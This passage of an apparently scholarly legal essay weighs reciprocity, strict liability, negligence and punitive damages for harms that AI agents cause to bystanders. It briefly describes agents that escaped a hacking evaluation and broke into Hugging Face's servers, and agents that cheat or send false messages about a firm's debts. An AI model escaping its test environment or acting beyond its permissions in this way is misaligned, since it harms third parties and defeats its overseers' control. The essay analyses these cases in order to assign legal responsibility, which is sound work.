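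A deeper reply can draw on the law professor Mark Geistfeld's *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts* (2014), which examines the Pareto principle. Under this principle, a change is acceptable if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so everyone affected could agree to it. Their agreement might matter simply because it is good evidence that the change makes people better off overall, or because people are entitled to a say in what others do to them.

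Geistfeld distinguishes the two with an example of 100 people choosing between two rules. Rule 1 makes each of them better off by one unit, for a total gain of 100. Rule 2 makes 99 of them better off by 1.1 units each and one person worse off by eight, for a total gain of 100.9. Everyone would accept rule 1 over having neither rule, but someone who cares only about the total has to treat that agreement as irrelevant and choose rule 2.

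This weakens the appeal of Kaplow and Shavell's argument, which is persuasive largely because imposing a rule that everyone would reject seems outrageous. But a theorist who would choose rule 2 is willing to set aside a rule that everyone would accept for a slightly larger sum. Such a theorist can still object that path C is worse for both people, but can't claim to be defending what people would agree to.

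Economists usually ask whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Under rule 2 they could, since the winners gain 108.9 units and the loser needs only eight. On the view that only welfare matters, the winners don't actually have to pay. Geistfeld argues that if agreement matters because of people's autonomy, and getting everyone's consent is impractical, the person who imposes the risk should generally have to compensate those who suffer from it. This applies only to conduct that doesn't disrespect the victim, so nobody can buy the right to commit an assault. The duty to compensate gives a bystander a claim against a careful operator without appealing directly to one-sidedness.

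Geistfeld's account also handles mutual risks better than Fletcher's. When people endanger one another equally, each also gains from everyone's freedom to act, so each would want the level of care that leaves them best off on balance. Geistfeld uses this to explain why ordinary drivers owe one another only reasonable care. By the same reasoning, the farmers would want strict liability, because it would leave them all better off. A theory of fairness can therefore support compensation for bystanders without making the farmers poorer.

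Compensation works less well when the harm is death. Money can make up for a canceled order, but Shavell notes that no amount could make up for a life. If fleet one paid $10 million for each pedestrian it killed, it would meet its financial obligations and still kill 15 more pedestrians a year than fleet two.

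## Applying the law of abnormally dangerous activities to agents

American courts rarely ask whether a risk was reciprocal. A bystander who wants compensation without proving carelessness is more likely to rely on strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the rule that makes a blasting company pay for the windows it breaks. The rule has justifications in fairness and economics, but it covers far fewer one-sided risks than Fletcher's test.

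### Six factors and two conditions

The rule exists in two versions, both from the Restatements, which state courts are free to adopt or reject. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints them. Under section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977), a court considers six factors:

- (a) whether there is a high risk of some harm to other people, their land or their movable property;
- (b) whether the harm is likely to be great;
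- (c) whether reasonable care would fail to eliminate the risk;
- (d) how uncommon the activity is;
- (e) how badly the activity suits the place;
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) replaces these factors with two conditions, and an activity must meet both. It must create a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. *Strict Liability*, a class handout from Lewis & Clark Law School, includes an exercise in applying the conditions to a farmer who burns off dry straw. Even with every reasonable precaution, such fires escape about one time in ten and are then likely to do substantial damage. The burning seems to meet the first condition, but it would fail the second if most people in the district burned their fields.

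Factors (a) and (b) determine expected harm, although Fletcher's test also depends on the size of a risk. Factor (f) weighs harms against benefits. Factors (d) and (e) fit reciprocity better, because uncommon activities are more likely to impose one-sided risks and Fletcher explained *Rylands* partly by how poorly the reservoir suited a mining district. Factor (c) fits either view, because if care removes the danger, negligence law can prevent the accidents and a careful person adds little to the background risk.

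The Third Restatement dropped factors (e) and (f). Without (f), the rule is closer to the view of Fletcher, who wanted people to pay for the injuries they cause even when their activities are useful. But dropping (e) removed a factor he could have used.

### Reciprocity in the official comments

The American Law Institute publishes its rules with comments that explain them. In *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, Simons (2009) found six reasons for strict liability in a 2005 draft of these comments. Two are economic and match Shavell's points about hidden precautions and activity levels. The other four concern fairness, and Simons thought the comments gave fairness more weight.

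One of the fairness reasons is reciprocity. According to the comments, careful drivers escape strict liability because their risks are "imposed by the many on each other". The comments also distinguish pets from wild animals, because so many households keep cats and dogs that the small dangers largely offset one another, whereas the few people who own wild animals endanger everyone else. Simons adds that a one-sided risk is a reason to make people pay for the harm their activity does, but not necessarily a reason to make them change the activity. Fletcher held the same position.

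The official comments therefore appeal to reciprocity, but the rule follows it only loosely. The comment on driving explains why one careful driver owes another nothing. But the exemption also protects a careful driver who hits a pedestrian, and the explanation doesn't work for a pedestrian who never drives.

Section 24(a) is based on another fairness reason, which resembles Keating's principle that those who gain from an activity should bear its costs. The section removes strict liability if the victim approached the activity "for the purpose of securing some benefit". If a plane crashes into a house in a state that applies strict liability to such damage, the homeowner doesn't have to prove carelessness, but an injured passenger does. If a zoo animal escapes, a neighbor it hurts can rely on strict liability, but an injured visitor cannot.

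This separates users of an agent from bystanders. If driverless taxis were abnormally dangerous, a pedestrian would have a strict liability claim but a passenger would not. The small businesses that automatically installed an agent's security repairs are harder to classify. They had never heard of the agent, but they had installed the free program for their own benefit. A court might treat them like zoo visitors and leave one business with its $50,000 loss, although the software company would have to pay under both Fletcher's test and Keating's principle.

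The comments also give weight to whether the defendant's activity was almost the only cause of the harm, as when blasting throws debris onto a neighbor's land. Simons rejects this rationale, much as Coase would, because the victim's presence is always a cause too.

Simons's broader complaint is that the reasons in the comments would justify more strict liability than the Restatement imposes. About half of US jurisdictions have gone further on dogs, with statutes that hold owners strictly liable for bites even if the dog had seemed peaceful. The reasons also cover more than the rule when applied to agents, since an office agent that imposes a one-sided risk fits the comment about reciprocity but may not meet the two conditions.

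### Indiana Harbor Belt and the question of care

The best-known decision on the six factors concerned a leaking railroad car. In January 1979, the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is toxic and flammable, into a leased tank car in Louisiana. A week later, workers at a rail yard near Chicago saw liquid gushing from an outlet on the car whose lid had broken. The authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours, and the state ordered the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which ran the yard, to clean up the soil and water. The railroad spent about $981,000 on the cleanup and sued Cyanamid to recover the money.

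The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable. In 1990, a federal appeals court reversed the decision in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, a leading economic theorist of law. Posner started from factor (c). He considered negligence the normal rule and saw no reason to abandon it if careful people could have prevented the accident. Acrylonitrile doesn't corrode the valves of a well-maintained car, so he concluded that somebody had failed to maintain or inspect this one properly. He thought the threat of a negligence suit was enough to discourage that.

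The trial judge had found that transporting large quantities of anything always carries some risk. Posner dismissed this as "a truism: anything can happen". He asked how likely a spill would be if everyone took care, and found nothing in the record to suggest that it would be likely.

Posner then asked whether strict liability would prompt some useful change other than greater care. In *Guille v. Swan*, the balloonist could not steer well enough to avoid the vegetable garden, but he could have flown in the countryside. Railroads have no similar option for chemicals because their lines meet in big cities. Sending every hazardous load around those cities would be extremely expensive and might cause more accidents by lengthening the journey or putting trains on worse track.

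He even suggested that the homes might be the inappropriate use of land near the yard, and compared living there to building a house between airport runways. This follows Coase's view of harm. Fletcher would have asked what danger the residents posed to the chemical trains, and they posed none. The railroad is a less clear case because handling such cars was its business and it had a contract with another railroad to do so.

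Simons reports that the drafters of the Third Restatement criticized Posner's analysis for leaving out ethical arguments for strict liability. But Posner's main question still matters, because their first condition requires a serious risk that remains when everyone is careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the same question about agents and asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for judging the harm if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties.

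### The breach, the taxi and the office agent

The six factors give mixed results for the three agents:

| Factor | Hugging Face breach | Driverless taxi and pedestrian | Office agent and furniture maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) High risk of some harm | Yes, if data counts | Depends on the crash rate | Only financial harm |
| (b) Harm likely to be great | Possibly | Yes | No |
| (c) Risk remains despite care | Doubtful | To some degree | Very little |
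| (d) Uncommon | Yes | Only if separate from ordinary driving | Perhaps, for now |
| (e) Wrong place | Arguably | No | No |
| (f) Danger outweighs value | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |

Porcaro calls the breach a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity (an older name for an abnormally dangerous one), because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. On Posner's reasoning, the lack of safeguards makes it a poor example. If missing safeguards caused the breach, as OpenAI's own account of its monitoring suggests, the answer is to require them.

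Hugging Face's best reply is to define the activity more narrowly, as testing how well agents can break into computers. Such a test has to let the agents try, sometimes with their usual restraints removed. These agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, and a careful tester might have missed it too. Some danger would therefore remain even with careful testing, but OpenAI's record does not show how much, because its own testing wasn't careful enough.

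Factor (e) is awkward to apply to software. The nearest equivalent to flying a balloon in the countryside is running the test on machines disconnected from the outside world. In Posner's view, strict liability encourages people to move an activity, which negligence law usually does not. But disconnecting a machine is also an ordinary precaution, and a jury could easily find it careless not to do so.

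The driverless taxi can kill, and some risk remains however carefully its operator runs it. But driving is the Restatement's example of a common activity. To apply strict liability, a court would have to treat driverless taxis as an activity separate from ordinary driving, which is hard to justify if they crash no more often than human drivers.

The pedestrian has a better argument by analogy to aircraft. Flying is now common and fairly safe, so it meets neither condition in section 20. But the drafters left open whether strict liability should apply when a plane damages property on the ground, because the owner of a house has done nothing to bring about the crash. A person standing on the sidewalk when a taxi mounts the curb is in much the same position. The analogy doesn't extend to someone crossing the road, who is also active, because the drafters thought strict liability less appealing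 when two active parties contribute to an accident.

The office agent barely fits the rule. It cost the furniture maker a $40,000 order but caused no physical damage, and the firm could have prevented the loss by having someone approve messages about debts. The risks in all three cases are one-sided, but none of the bystanders can count on winning under section 20.

### Data theft and financial loss

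The requirement of physical harm is the main obstacle in two of these cases. The Second Restatement covers harm to people, land and movable property, and the Third covers "physical harm". Neither obviously covers copied files, stolen passwords or a canceled order.

Hugging Face could point out that it had to rebuild some of its servers. The railroad in *Indiana Harbor Belt* was also suing over the cost of a cleanup, and Posner did not reject its claim for that reason. But the chemical had gone into the ground, whereas a server that works again after its software is reinstalled has arguably suffered no physical damage. Even if the servers counted as physically damaged, strict liability under the Second Restatement covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, which for a hacking test is mainly the theft or corruption of information.

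Porcaro concedes this difficulty but thinks courts could stretch the rule, especially where digital attacks create physical dangers. If the agents had broken into a water company and shut off its pumps, for example, physical harm would be much easier to show.

Courts have extended strict liability before. From 1893, New York applied it to blasting only if the explosion threw rocks or other material onto the victim's property. If a shock wave did the damage, the victim had to prove negligence. In *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), contractors digging a tunnel set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a Brooklyn garage, which was wrecked. New York's highest court abandoned the distinction, reasoning that the issue was who should pay for the damage, not whether the contractors were allowed to blast. But because the garage had suffered physical damage, the court only had to change the rule about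 how an explosion must cause harm. Hugging Face would need a court to change the definition of harm itself.

Fletcher's comparison of risks doesn't depend on whether the loss is physical. If the aim is equal security, a business that loses its most important customer may have more to complain about than one that loses a window. Limiting liability to physical harm keeps the number of claims manageable, since one false message or stolen password can cause a long chain of financial losses, but that reason is practical and unrelated to reciprocity.

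Ramakrishnan would deal with nonphysical losses through negligence law. He proposes that developers owe a duty of care to people who suffer economic or emotional harm when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's servers clearly qualifies, but confusing two furniture makers probably doesn't. This change might help Hugging Face, which has good evidence of carelessness, more than strict liability limited to physical harm would.

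### Developers that sell or release a model

A second obstacle protects developers whose models other people use. Posner insisted that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances. A manufacturer isn't engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity just because its product becomes dangerous after leaving the factory, even if that was foreseeable. Cyanamid made the chemical, but the relevant activity was transporting it through a city.

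Acrylonitrile ranked 53rd on a list of 125 hazardous materials that railroads carry in large volumes. The railroad's lawyer admitted that if Cyanamid was strictly liable, so were the shippers of the 52 more hazardous materials, and perhaps the shippers of the rest as well. A similar rule for AI could make a developer strictly liable for everything its customers do with a model.

This obstacle doesn't help OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. It matters more when another firm operates the agent, but whether the developer then resembles a manufacturer depends on how it supplies the model. A developer that lets people download a model is like a manufacturer whose product has left the factory. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch or stop it, which is closer to storing a dangerous chemical, an activity for which some courts impose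 strict liability. Posner distinguished the storage cases partly because someone who stores a chemical has more control over it than someone who ships it.

Because of this difference, a developer could reduce its exposure to strict liability by releasing a model for anyone to download, even though it would then have no way to shut the model off. Kolt's warning about rewarding people for losing control applies here too.

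Posner thought there would have been "an argument" for making manufacturers strictly liable if Cyanamid could have prevented accidents by making a less hazardous chemical for the same purpose. Developers can often make a much safer agent for the same purpose, as the wide range of cheating rates that Gray Swan found shows. An agent doesn't have to cheat to pay a firm's invoices, whereas a factory that needs acrylonitrile may have no good substitute for it.

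### The case for extending strict liability

At a 2026 robotics conference, Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo asked whether AI is more like a hot air balloon or a railroad. net.wars' *The railway and the balloon* (2026) recounts that nineteenth-century American law made balloonists strictly liable because nobody could control a balloon. Railroads disrupted far more lives but were more predictable, so they were liable only for carelessness. Agents seem closer to balloons in this respect, since even their developers have trouble predicting what they will do.

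In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues for strict liability on the basis of this unpredictability. She applies the six factors to a widely used program that predicts which patients need extra care, and that favored White patients over Black ones. She concludes that the program arguably qualifies as abnormally dangerous. Henson would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous uses of AI that injure people or damage land or personal property. She would also drop the factors on common usage and location for AI.

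Dropping common usage from the test would prevent victims from losing protection as agents spread. The health care program is a less convincing example. A careful developer could have checked for unequal treatment before release, and if the developer could also have corrected the problem, Posner would leave the case to negligence law.

Henson thinks victims will struggle to prove negligence because agents are unpredictable, which makes it hard to say what harm a developer should have foreseen. But section 20 also requires a foreseeable risk, so if nobody could have foreseen the harm, strict liability under that section would fail for the same reason.

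A better version of the argument relies on the earlier distinction between the kind of harm a developer can foresee and the exact steps its agent takes. If the developer has a way to prevent that kind of harm and doesn't use it, negligence law is enough. Strict liability makes a difference when developers can foresee the kind of harm but nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars go further and, because AI is unpredictable, regard existing liability rules as inadequate.

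Henson also wants insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 for nuclear power. Each nuclear operator buys its own insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, all the operators contribute up to a limit. After a sufficiently serious accident, they also give up their usual defenses, so victims have to prove only what caused their injury and how much it cost them. A similar pool for AI could pay when thousands of copies of an agent fail together and the damages exceed what one firm can afford.

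Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, also argues for strict liability for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan cites him for the idea that courts might judge general-purpose models more strictly than models built for one job. That would put the office agent under a stricter standard than a taxi controlled by a specialized driving model. The distinction makes sense if the concern is unpredictability, but it is a poor measure of danger to bystanders, because only the taxi is likely to kill someone.

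Porcaro argues for strict liability on the basis of what the models can do. Developers report that their models are getting much better at breaking into computers and admit that safeguards are imperfect, so some risk to other people's systems will remain whatever precautions developers take. Porcaro would let the victim recover the full loss from either the company that hosts the model or the one that uses it. He also argues that under strict liability, juries would not have to interpret the latest AI research to decide what reasonable care requires.

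That last advantage is smaller than it looks, because before imposing strict liability, a court has to find that a serious risk remains even with reasonable care. This requires some idea of what reasonable care can achieve. But the court could settle this once for an activity, such as testing models' hacking skills, rather than after every accident.

### Misuse and malfunction

As Ramakrishnan's example of the request for code showed, strict liability can discourage useful tasks that criminals might misuse. A court would struggle to avoid this by limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities, because the knowledge that lets a model repair a security flaw also helps it exploit one. Ramakrishnan stresses that the same model can be a tool, a speaker or an agent in many fields, and thinks negligence law suits it better because courts can then consider the circumstances of each use.

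Courts have faced a similar problem with animals. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), a ram attacked a farmer and broke five of his ribs. The farmer wanted the court to make all ram owners strictly liable because rams are well known to be dangerous. The Washington Court of Appeals refused, because an owner is strictly liable only if he knows or should know that his own animal is unusually dangerous for its kind, and this ram had been friendly.

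A comparable rule for AI would make an operator strictly liable if it chose a model with a known record of behaving much worse than similar models. Courts would not have to separate good capabilities from bad ones, and published tests could show what the operator should have known. The rule would also fit Fletcher's account of excess risk. But it would not cover a danger that all the leading models shared, since no single model would then be unusual.

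Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule within negligence law to address the difficulty of proving carelessness. The rule would apply when a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Courts already apply a similar rule to defective products.

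Hugging Face would show that OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, without having to identify the missing alarm or faulty setting. This would help a bystander because the developer and operator hold nearly all the evidence about how an agent was trained and supervised. The jury could still rule for the developer if it believed the developer had been careful.

The court in *Spano* considered a very similar rule, which already allowed New York juries to infer carelessness from extensive blast damage. It decided that this was not enough, because a blaster could still avoid paying by proving that he had been careful, although blasting remains dangerous however careful he is. The malfunction rule has the same gap. How much the gap matters for agents, like the answer to Posner's question, depends on how often they do serious harm despite good precautions. If most incidents resemble the Hugging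 Face breach, Ramakrishnan's rule would compensate most victims. If agents keep breaking into other people's systems after developers tighten their precautions, the case for strict liability becomes much stronger.

### Whether any theory supports strict liability for AI alone

In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) argues against applying strict liability to every harm from AI, because AI systems differ too much from one another. A treadmill that uses AI, for example, is far less dangerous than a demolition robot. He thinks negligence and products liability, which covers defective products, are flexible enough for most cases, as they were for earlier technologies. He would have legislatures write specific rules for potential catastrophes and have insurance pay for most harms that tort law doesn't cover.

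Henderson also contends that no current theory of tort could justify one set of rules for AI and another for everything else. Fletcher's theory supports this claim because it compares risks in the same way whether a person or a machine creates them. Tilley's theory comes closer to singling out AI because its objection is to handing work over to something that cannot care about people. But that objection also applies to dynamite, and it does not apply to AI that only assists human judgment.

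This refutes the case for a special rule for AI, but it does not justify current law. A court that followed the reciprocity principle would extend strict liability to one-sided risks from agents and from many human activities, including ordinary driving near pedestrians. Henderson's point about treadmills does not count against this, because a home treadmill poses hardly any risk to the neighbors.

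Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey take a position between Henson's and Henderson's. In *Untangling AI Liability*, which LexBlog summarizes, they criticize scholars who have either been defeated by AI's lack of transparency or dealt with its harms one at a time. They would choose among negligence, products liability, strict liability and legislation according to how people use the AI system. That approach fits the three cases here better than any single rule would, but choosing a rule for each use still requires a principle, and reciprocity and expected harm would often lead to different rules.

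### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether running an AI agent is an abnormally dangerous activity. At the end of July, Porcaro said it was only a matter of time before someone filed a lawsuit arguing that it is. A nonprofit and California's attorney general have each sued OpenAI since then, but accounts of those suits describe other grounds.

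Nguyen and colleagues note that no US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. The European Union will apply it to those released on or after December 9, 2026. Ramakrishnan describes a first major wave of American tort suits over general-purpose models, but many of the alleged harms, such as suicides that chatbots encouraged, were to users, so these cases may reveal little about liability to bystanders.

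### How jurors reassign an agent's blame

If courts stay with negligence, juries will often have to divide fault between companies and victims. This might go wrong as it did in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where mock jurors moved an AI system's share of the blame onto the victim or the user. The experiment used four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. In each case, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and, at first, the AI system.

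Participants blamed the AI more often in cases with signs that the company had contributed to the harm. They assigned it some fault in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. The researchers then traced this blame in 97 judgments. In 71, the company took on less than the AI's full share, and more of the blame went to the victim, the user or both.

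The researchers also used a less demanding standard, under which the company only had to absorb blame in proportion to its original share. This is probably the fairer comparison, since a juror who removes one party may simply scale up everyone else's share. Even by this standard, 26 of the jurors' 95 revised judgments put more blame on the victim or user than rescaling would have.

One participant's answers show what this could cost a victim. For the leaked manuscript, the participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After removing the AI, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the company had absorbed all of the AI's original share, a victim who lost $100,000 could have recovered $90,000, including $55,000 from the company. Under the revised figures, the victim could recover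 $75,000, including $30,000 from the company.

In the last part of the experiment, participants divided the fault again while a calculator showed how much money each party would pay or receive. Some of them learned about rules with a sharp cutoff, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. They changed their findings enough to cross a cutoff in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned about such a rule. One juror reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

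The experiment did not test strict liability, and its victims had all done something that contributed to their losses. Under strict liability, the victim would no longer have to show that the company was careless, so it would matter less if jurors blamed the machine instead. But under the Third Restatement, a careless victim receives less compensation even in strict liability cases, so a jury could still decide that Hugging Face should have protected its servers better and reduce its damages.

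Nguyen and colleagues recommend letting a victim collect the full award from any company or user that was careless with generative AI. In the manuscript case, this would protect the victim if the user had no money, because the company would have to pay the whole $75,000 instead of only $30,000. The victim would still lose $15,000 because the juror moved some of the machine's blame onto the victim.

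## Deciding what a failed test justifies: payment, conditions or a ban

On Fletcher's theory, an operator whose agent fails the reciprocity test must compensate the bystanders the agent injures, but may keep running the agent unchanged. A regulator who wants to require a safeguard or shut the agent down needs an argument beyond reciprocity.

The reciprocity test does not set an acceptable level of risk. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, points out that people can impose equal risks on one another at any level. Careful drivers impose reciprocal risks whether the speed limit is 55 miles an hour or 100. Even when a risk is one-sided, equality can be restored in two ways. In *Rylands*, the English courts made the owner of the reservoir pay. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and damaged a neighbor's property, and New York's highest court refused to award damages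 without proof of negligence, partly because the neighbor was free to impose the same sort of risk himself. Keating observes that the English solution discourages danger, while New York's encourages everyone to "level up" the risks they impose.

A supplier exposed to a firm's unreliable agent could likewise make the risks reciprocal by running an equally unreliable one. Fletcher's principle entitles people to as much security as everyone can share, but a regulator can't work out how much that is by comparing two parties' risks. Keating would add that a risk has to be worth running, and that safety is especially urgent because people can't lead lives of their own without it.

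Three proposals for filling the gap give different answers about a case that the reciprocity test left unsettled, the two driverless fleets in the city where half the residents only ride and the other half only walk. Each resident's yearly risk of death, in millionths, is:

| | Rider | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 120 | 80 |
| Fleet one | 10 | 90 |
| Fleet two | 10 | 60 |

### Sven Ove Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

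In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the presumption that nobody may expose another person to a risk, but he allows exceptions because social life would otherwise be impossible. Like Fletcher, he lets people accept a risk in return for imposing a similar one, but he also lets them trade one kind of risk for another, or a risk for a benefit. For Hansson, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

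Fleet one seems to break this rule if it replaces human drivers, because the walker's risk rises from 80 to 90 and she gets no rides in return. The operator could fix this without taking the cars off the road, for instance by paying for raised crossings that brought her risk well below 80. A rule like Hansson's supports conditions more readily than bans, since a system that disadvantages someone can often be changed so that it doesn't.

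Fleet two lowers the walker's risk to 60 in a million, but compared with a street that has no motor vehicles, she bears all of that risk for a service she never uses. The operator would answer that shops get their goods by road and that an ambulance will come if she falls ill. Hansson can count those benefits, unlike Fletcher, but the more a "system" includes, the easier it is for any firm to pass the test. The operator of an office agent could claim that a furniture maker gains from the cheap software that agents make possible, even if the maker has just lost a customer because of the agent.

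The best limit is to count only benefits that would disappear along with the risk. The furniture maker would still have its cheap software if a person approved every message about debts, so the software doesn't justify sending those messages without approval. Similarly, riders would be just as safe in fleet two as in fleet one, so their safety doesn't justify the extra danger that fleet one imposes on walkers.

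Hansson also requires the system to be fair, so an operator cannot offer walkers a trivial benefit and keep the rest. He gives no formula for a fair share. Fleet two cuts each rider's risk by 110 in a million and each walker's by 20, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is fair. Compensation for injured walkers would make it fairer, so Hansson's rule supports payment as well as conditions.

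### Keating on precautions that cost more than they save

Keating thinks the Hand formula requires too little precaution when the harm is death or devastating injury. *Rawls in Tort Theory* (Zipursky, 2004) explains that, for Keating, a reasonable person puts other people's security ahead of economic costs, even costs shared by a great many people. On this view, carmakers should fit a critically important safety device even if it will matter to only a few people and millions will pay for it.

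In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), Keating found a workable version of this idea in American safety statutes. It would require anyone who imposes a significant risk of grave injury to reduce that risk as far as feasible. They could stop only when further precautions would threaten the activity's survival.

Suppose a better sensor would cut the pedestrian deaths fleet two causes from 30 a year to 25, at a cost of $150 million a year. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the sensor prevents $50 million of harm a year, which is less than it costs, so the Hand formula doesn't require it. Keating's rule does, as long as the taxi service can survive the expense, which comes to $300 a year for each of the 500,000 riders.

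One objection is that an expensive precaution can increase deaths. If higher fares shifted a tenth of the city's travel back to human drivers, total deaths would rise from 35 a year to 37. Pedestrian deaths would still fall, from 30 to 26.5, but deaths inside vehicles would rise from 5 to 10.5. Keating could reply that the people who went back to driving had chosen their own danger and the pedestrians had not. That reply is partly convincing, but a city would do better to subsidize the sensor than to let its price push people back into more dangerous cars.

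The rule applies only to grave harm, such as losing a leg. A canceled order is serious for a furniture maker but not grave, so weighing costs and benefits is still a sensible way to decide how many messages an office agent's operator should check. The rule does apply to an agent that could break into a water company and shut off its pumps, because that agent threatens people's lives, even though its actions are as digital as the office agent's.

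### What an exposed person could reasonably reject

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that conduct is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. To judge a risk, they compare the strongest complaint any one person would have against allowing it with the strongest complaint any one person would have against forbidding it, without adding up different people's complaints.

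The result depends on when we measure a person's complaint. If a company already knew that a particular walker was going to die, her complaint would be the loss of her life, and hardly any saving could outweigh it. Judging every risk this way would rule out much of ordinary life, because almost anything enough people do will eventually kill someone. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick instead measures people's complaints by their prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt.

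On that view, a walker can't reasonably reject fleet one if the only alternative is human drivers. Fleet one adds 10 in a million to her risk, but refusing it would leave each rider with an extra 110 in a million. Hansson's rule led to the opposite answer because it protects the walker from being made worse off for someone else's benefit.

The answer changes once fleet two is available. Suppose it costs $50 million a year more to run, or $100 for each rider. The walker's complaint against fleet one is now an extra risk of 30 in a million, which is worth $300 if a death is valued at $10 million. This outweighs the rider's $100, so the operator may not run fleet one. By the same measure, riders could reject the sensor, since it would cost each of them $300 and reduce a walker's risk by only 10 in a million, which is worth $100. Contractualists don't have to put a price on risk like this, but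 they can't avoid some comparison of this kind.

Comparing individuals' complaints has a serious weakness when an agent can affect a great many people. If an agent exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-billion chance of death, it can be expected to kill eight of them. Yet nobody has much of a complaint beforehand, and an operator that stood to gain $1,000 would have a stronger complaint against a ban. The reciprocity test has the same weakness, as the case of many copies failing together showed. A regulator therefore also has to consider the total expected harm.

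In *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), James Lenman puts more weight on how the person imposing the risk behaves. Roughly, someone who puts others at risk should be able to tell each of them honestly that concern for their safety guided what he did, even though he couldn't promise that they would be unharmed. OpenAI would have had trouble saying this to Hugging Face after OpenAI staff saw the June 27 alert and let the evaluation continue.

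Rules that apply before anyone is hurt also face an objection from Hurd, who denied that an unknown risk is bad for the person exposed to it. John Oberdiek answers in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk can take away a person's safe options. If someone sets traps in a field, a person crossing it has fewer safe paths, even if she misses every trap and never learns they were there. Hurd could reply that she has lost little if she would have taken the same path anyway. But if Oberdiek is right, a bystander has grounds to object while the agent is still running, and a regulator doesn't have to wait for an accident to act.

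### When payment cannot replace prevention

Payment cannot make up for a death, as the comparison of the two fleets showed. Keating (2025) rejects the idea that strict liability leaves people free to inflict harm as long as they pay for it. On his account, injuring someone and then failing to compensate her is a wrong, but the injury still matters morally even if she is compensated. An operator that can prevent deaths should do so rather than just set aside money to pay for them.

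Money also fails when the loss is larger than the firm. If a firm has assets A and causes a loss L, it will pay at most the smaller of the two. Suppose a firm with $2 billion in assets runs agents that have a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and a 0.01% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is

(1% × $100 million) + (0.01% × $100 billion) = $1 million + $10 million = $11 million a year

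but the firm can expect to pay only

(1% × $100 million) + (0.01% × $2 billion) = $1 million + $0.2 million = $1.2 million a year.

A safeguard that halved both risks would prevent $5.5 million of expected harm. If it cost $3 million a year, the firm ought to install it, but doing so would save the firm only $600,000. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because a bankrupt firm can't pay under any rule.

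In the worst cases, the harm destroys the means of paying. An attack on the banking system could ruin the firm, its insurer and many of its victims at once, and a catastrophe that killed most of humanity would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. The prospect of paying damages therefore has almost no effect on an operator's choices about these risks.

### Gabriel Weil on punitive damages

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes charging firms for the risk of disaster while they can still pay. When an agent causes an accident that could have been much worse, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation. These damages would reflect the risk of disasters for which nobody could collect compensation.

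In the example, the firm could not pay for $98 billion of the disaster, an expected loss of $9.8 million a year. The smaller accident happens about once a century, so a court that wanted to recover the whole amount from such accidents would have to add $980 million to each award:

$9.8 million ÷ 1% = $980 million

The firm would then expect to pay the full $11 million a year, and the $3 million safeguard would be worth buying.

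The Hugging Face breach is the sort of accident Weil means, because the loss was modest but similar agents attacking a more sensitive target could have done far more damage. A false message about a furniture maker's debts would not qualify. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so Weil would have to persuade them, or a legislature, to drop that requirement.

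Under the proposal, a court would have the difficult task of estimating the probability of a disaster that had never happened. Two ways of counting the same few incidents at Anthropic gave rates that differed by a factor of about 3,000. Even with perfect estimates, the method works only if smaller accidents are common enough for the charge to be spread across them. If the disaster in the example were ten times as likely, the punitive award would be $9.8 billion, nearly five times what the firm owns. An agent that caused no smaller accidents before a disaster would never be charged.

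The US Constitution may be another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. Punitive damages of $980 million on top of $100 million in compensation would be just under that ratio, and $9.8 billion would be far over it. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Most of Weil's award would be for harm to such people, and that harm would not have happened.

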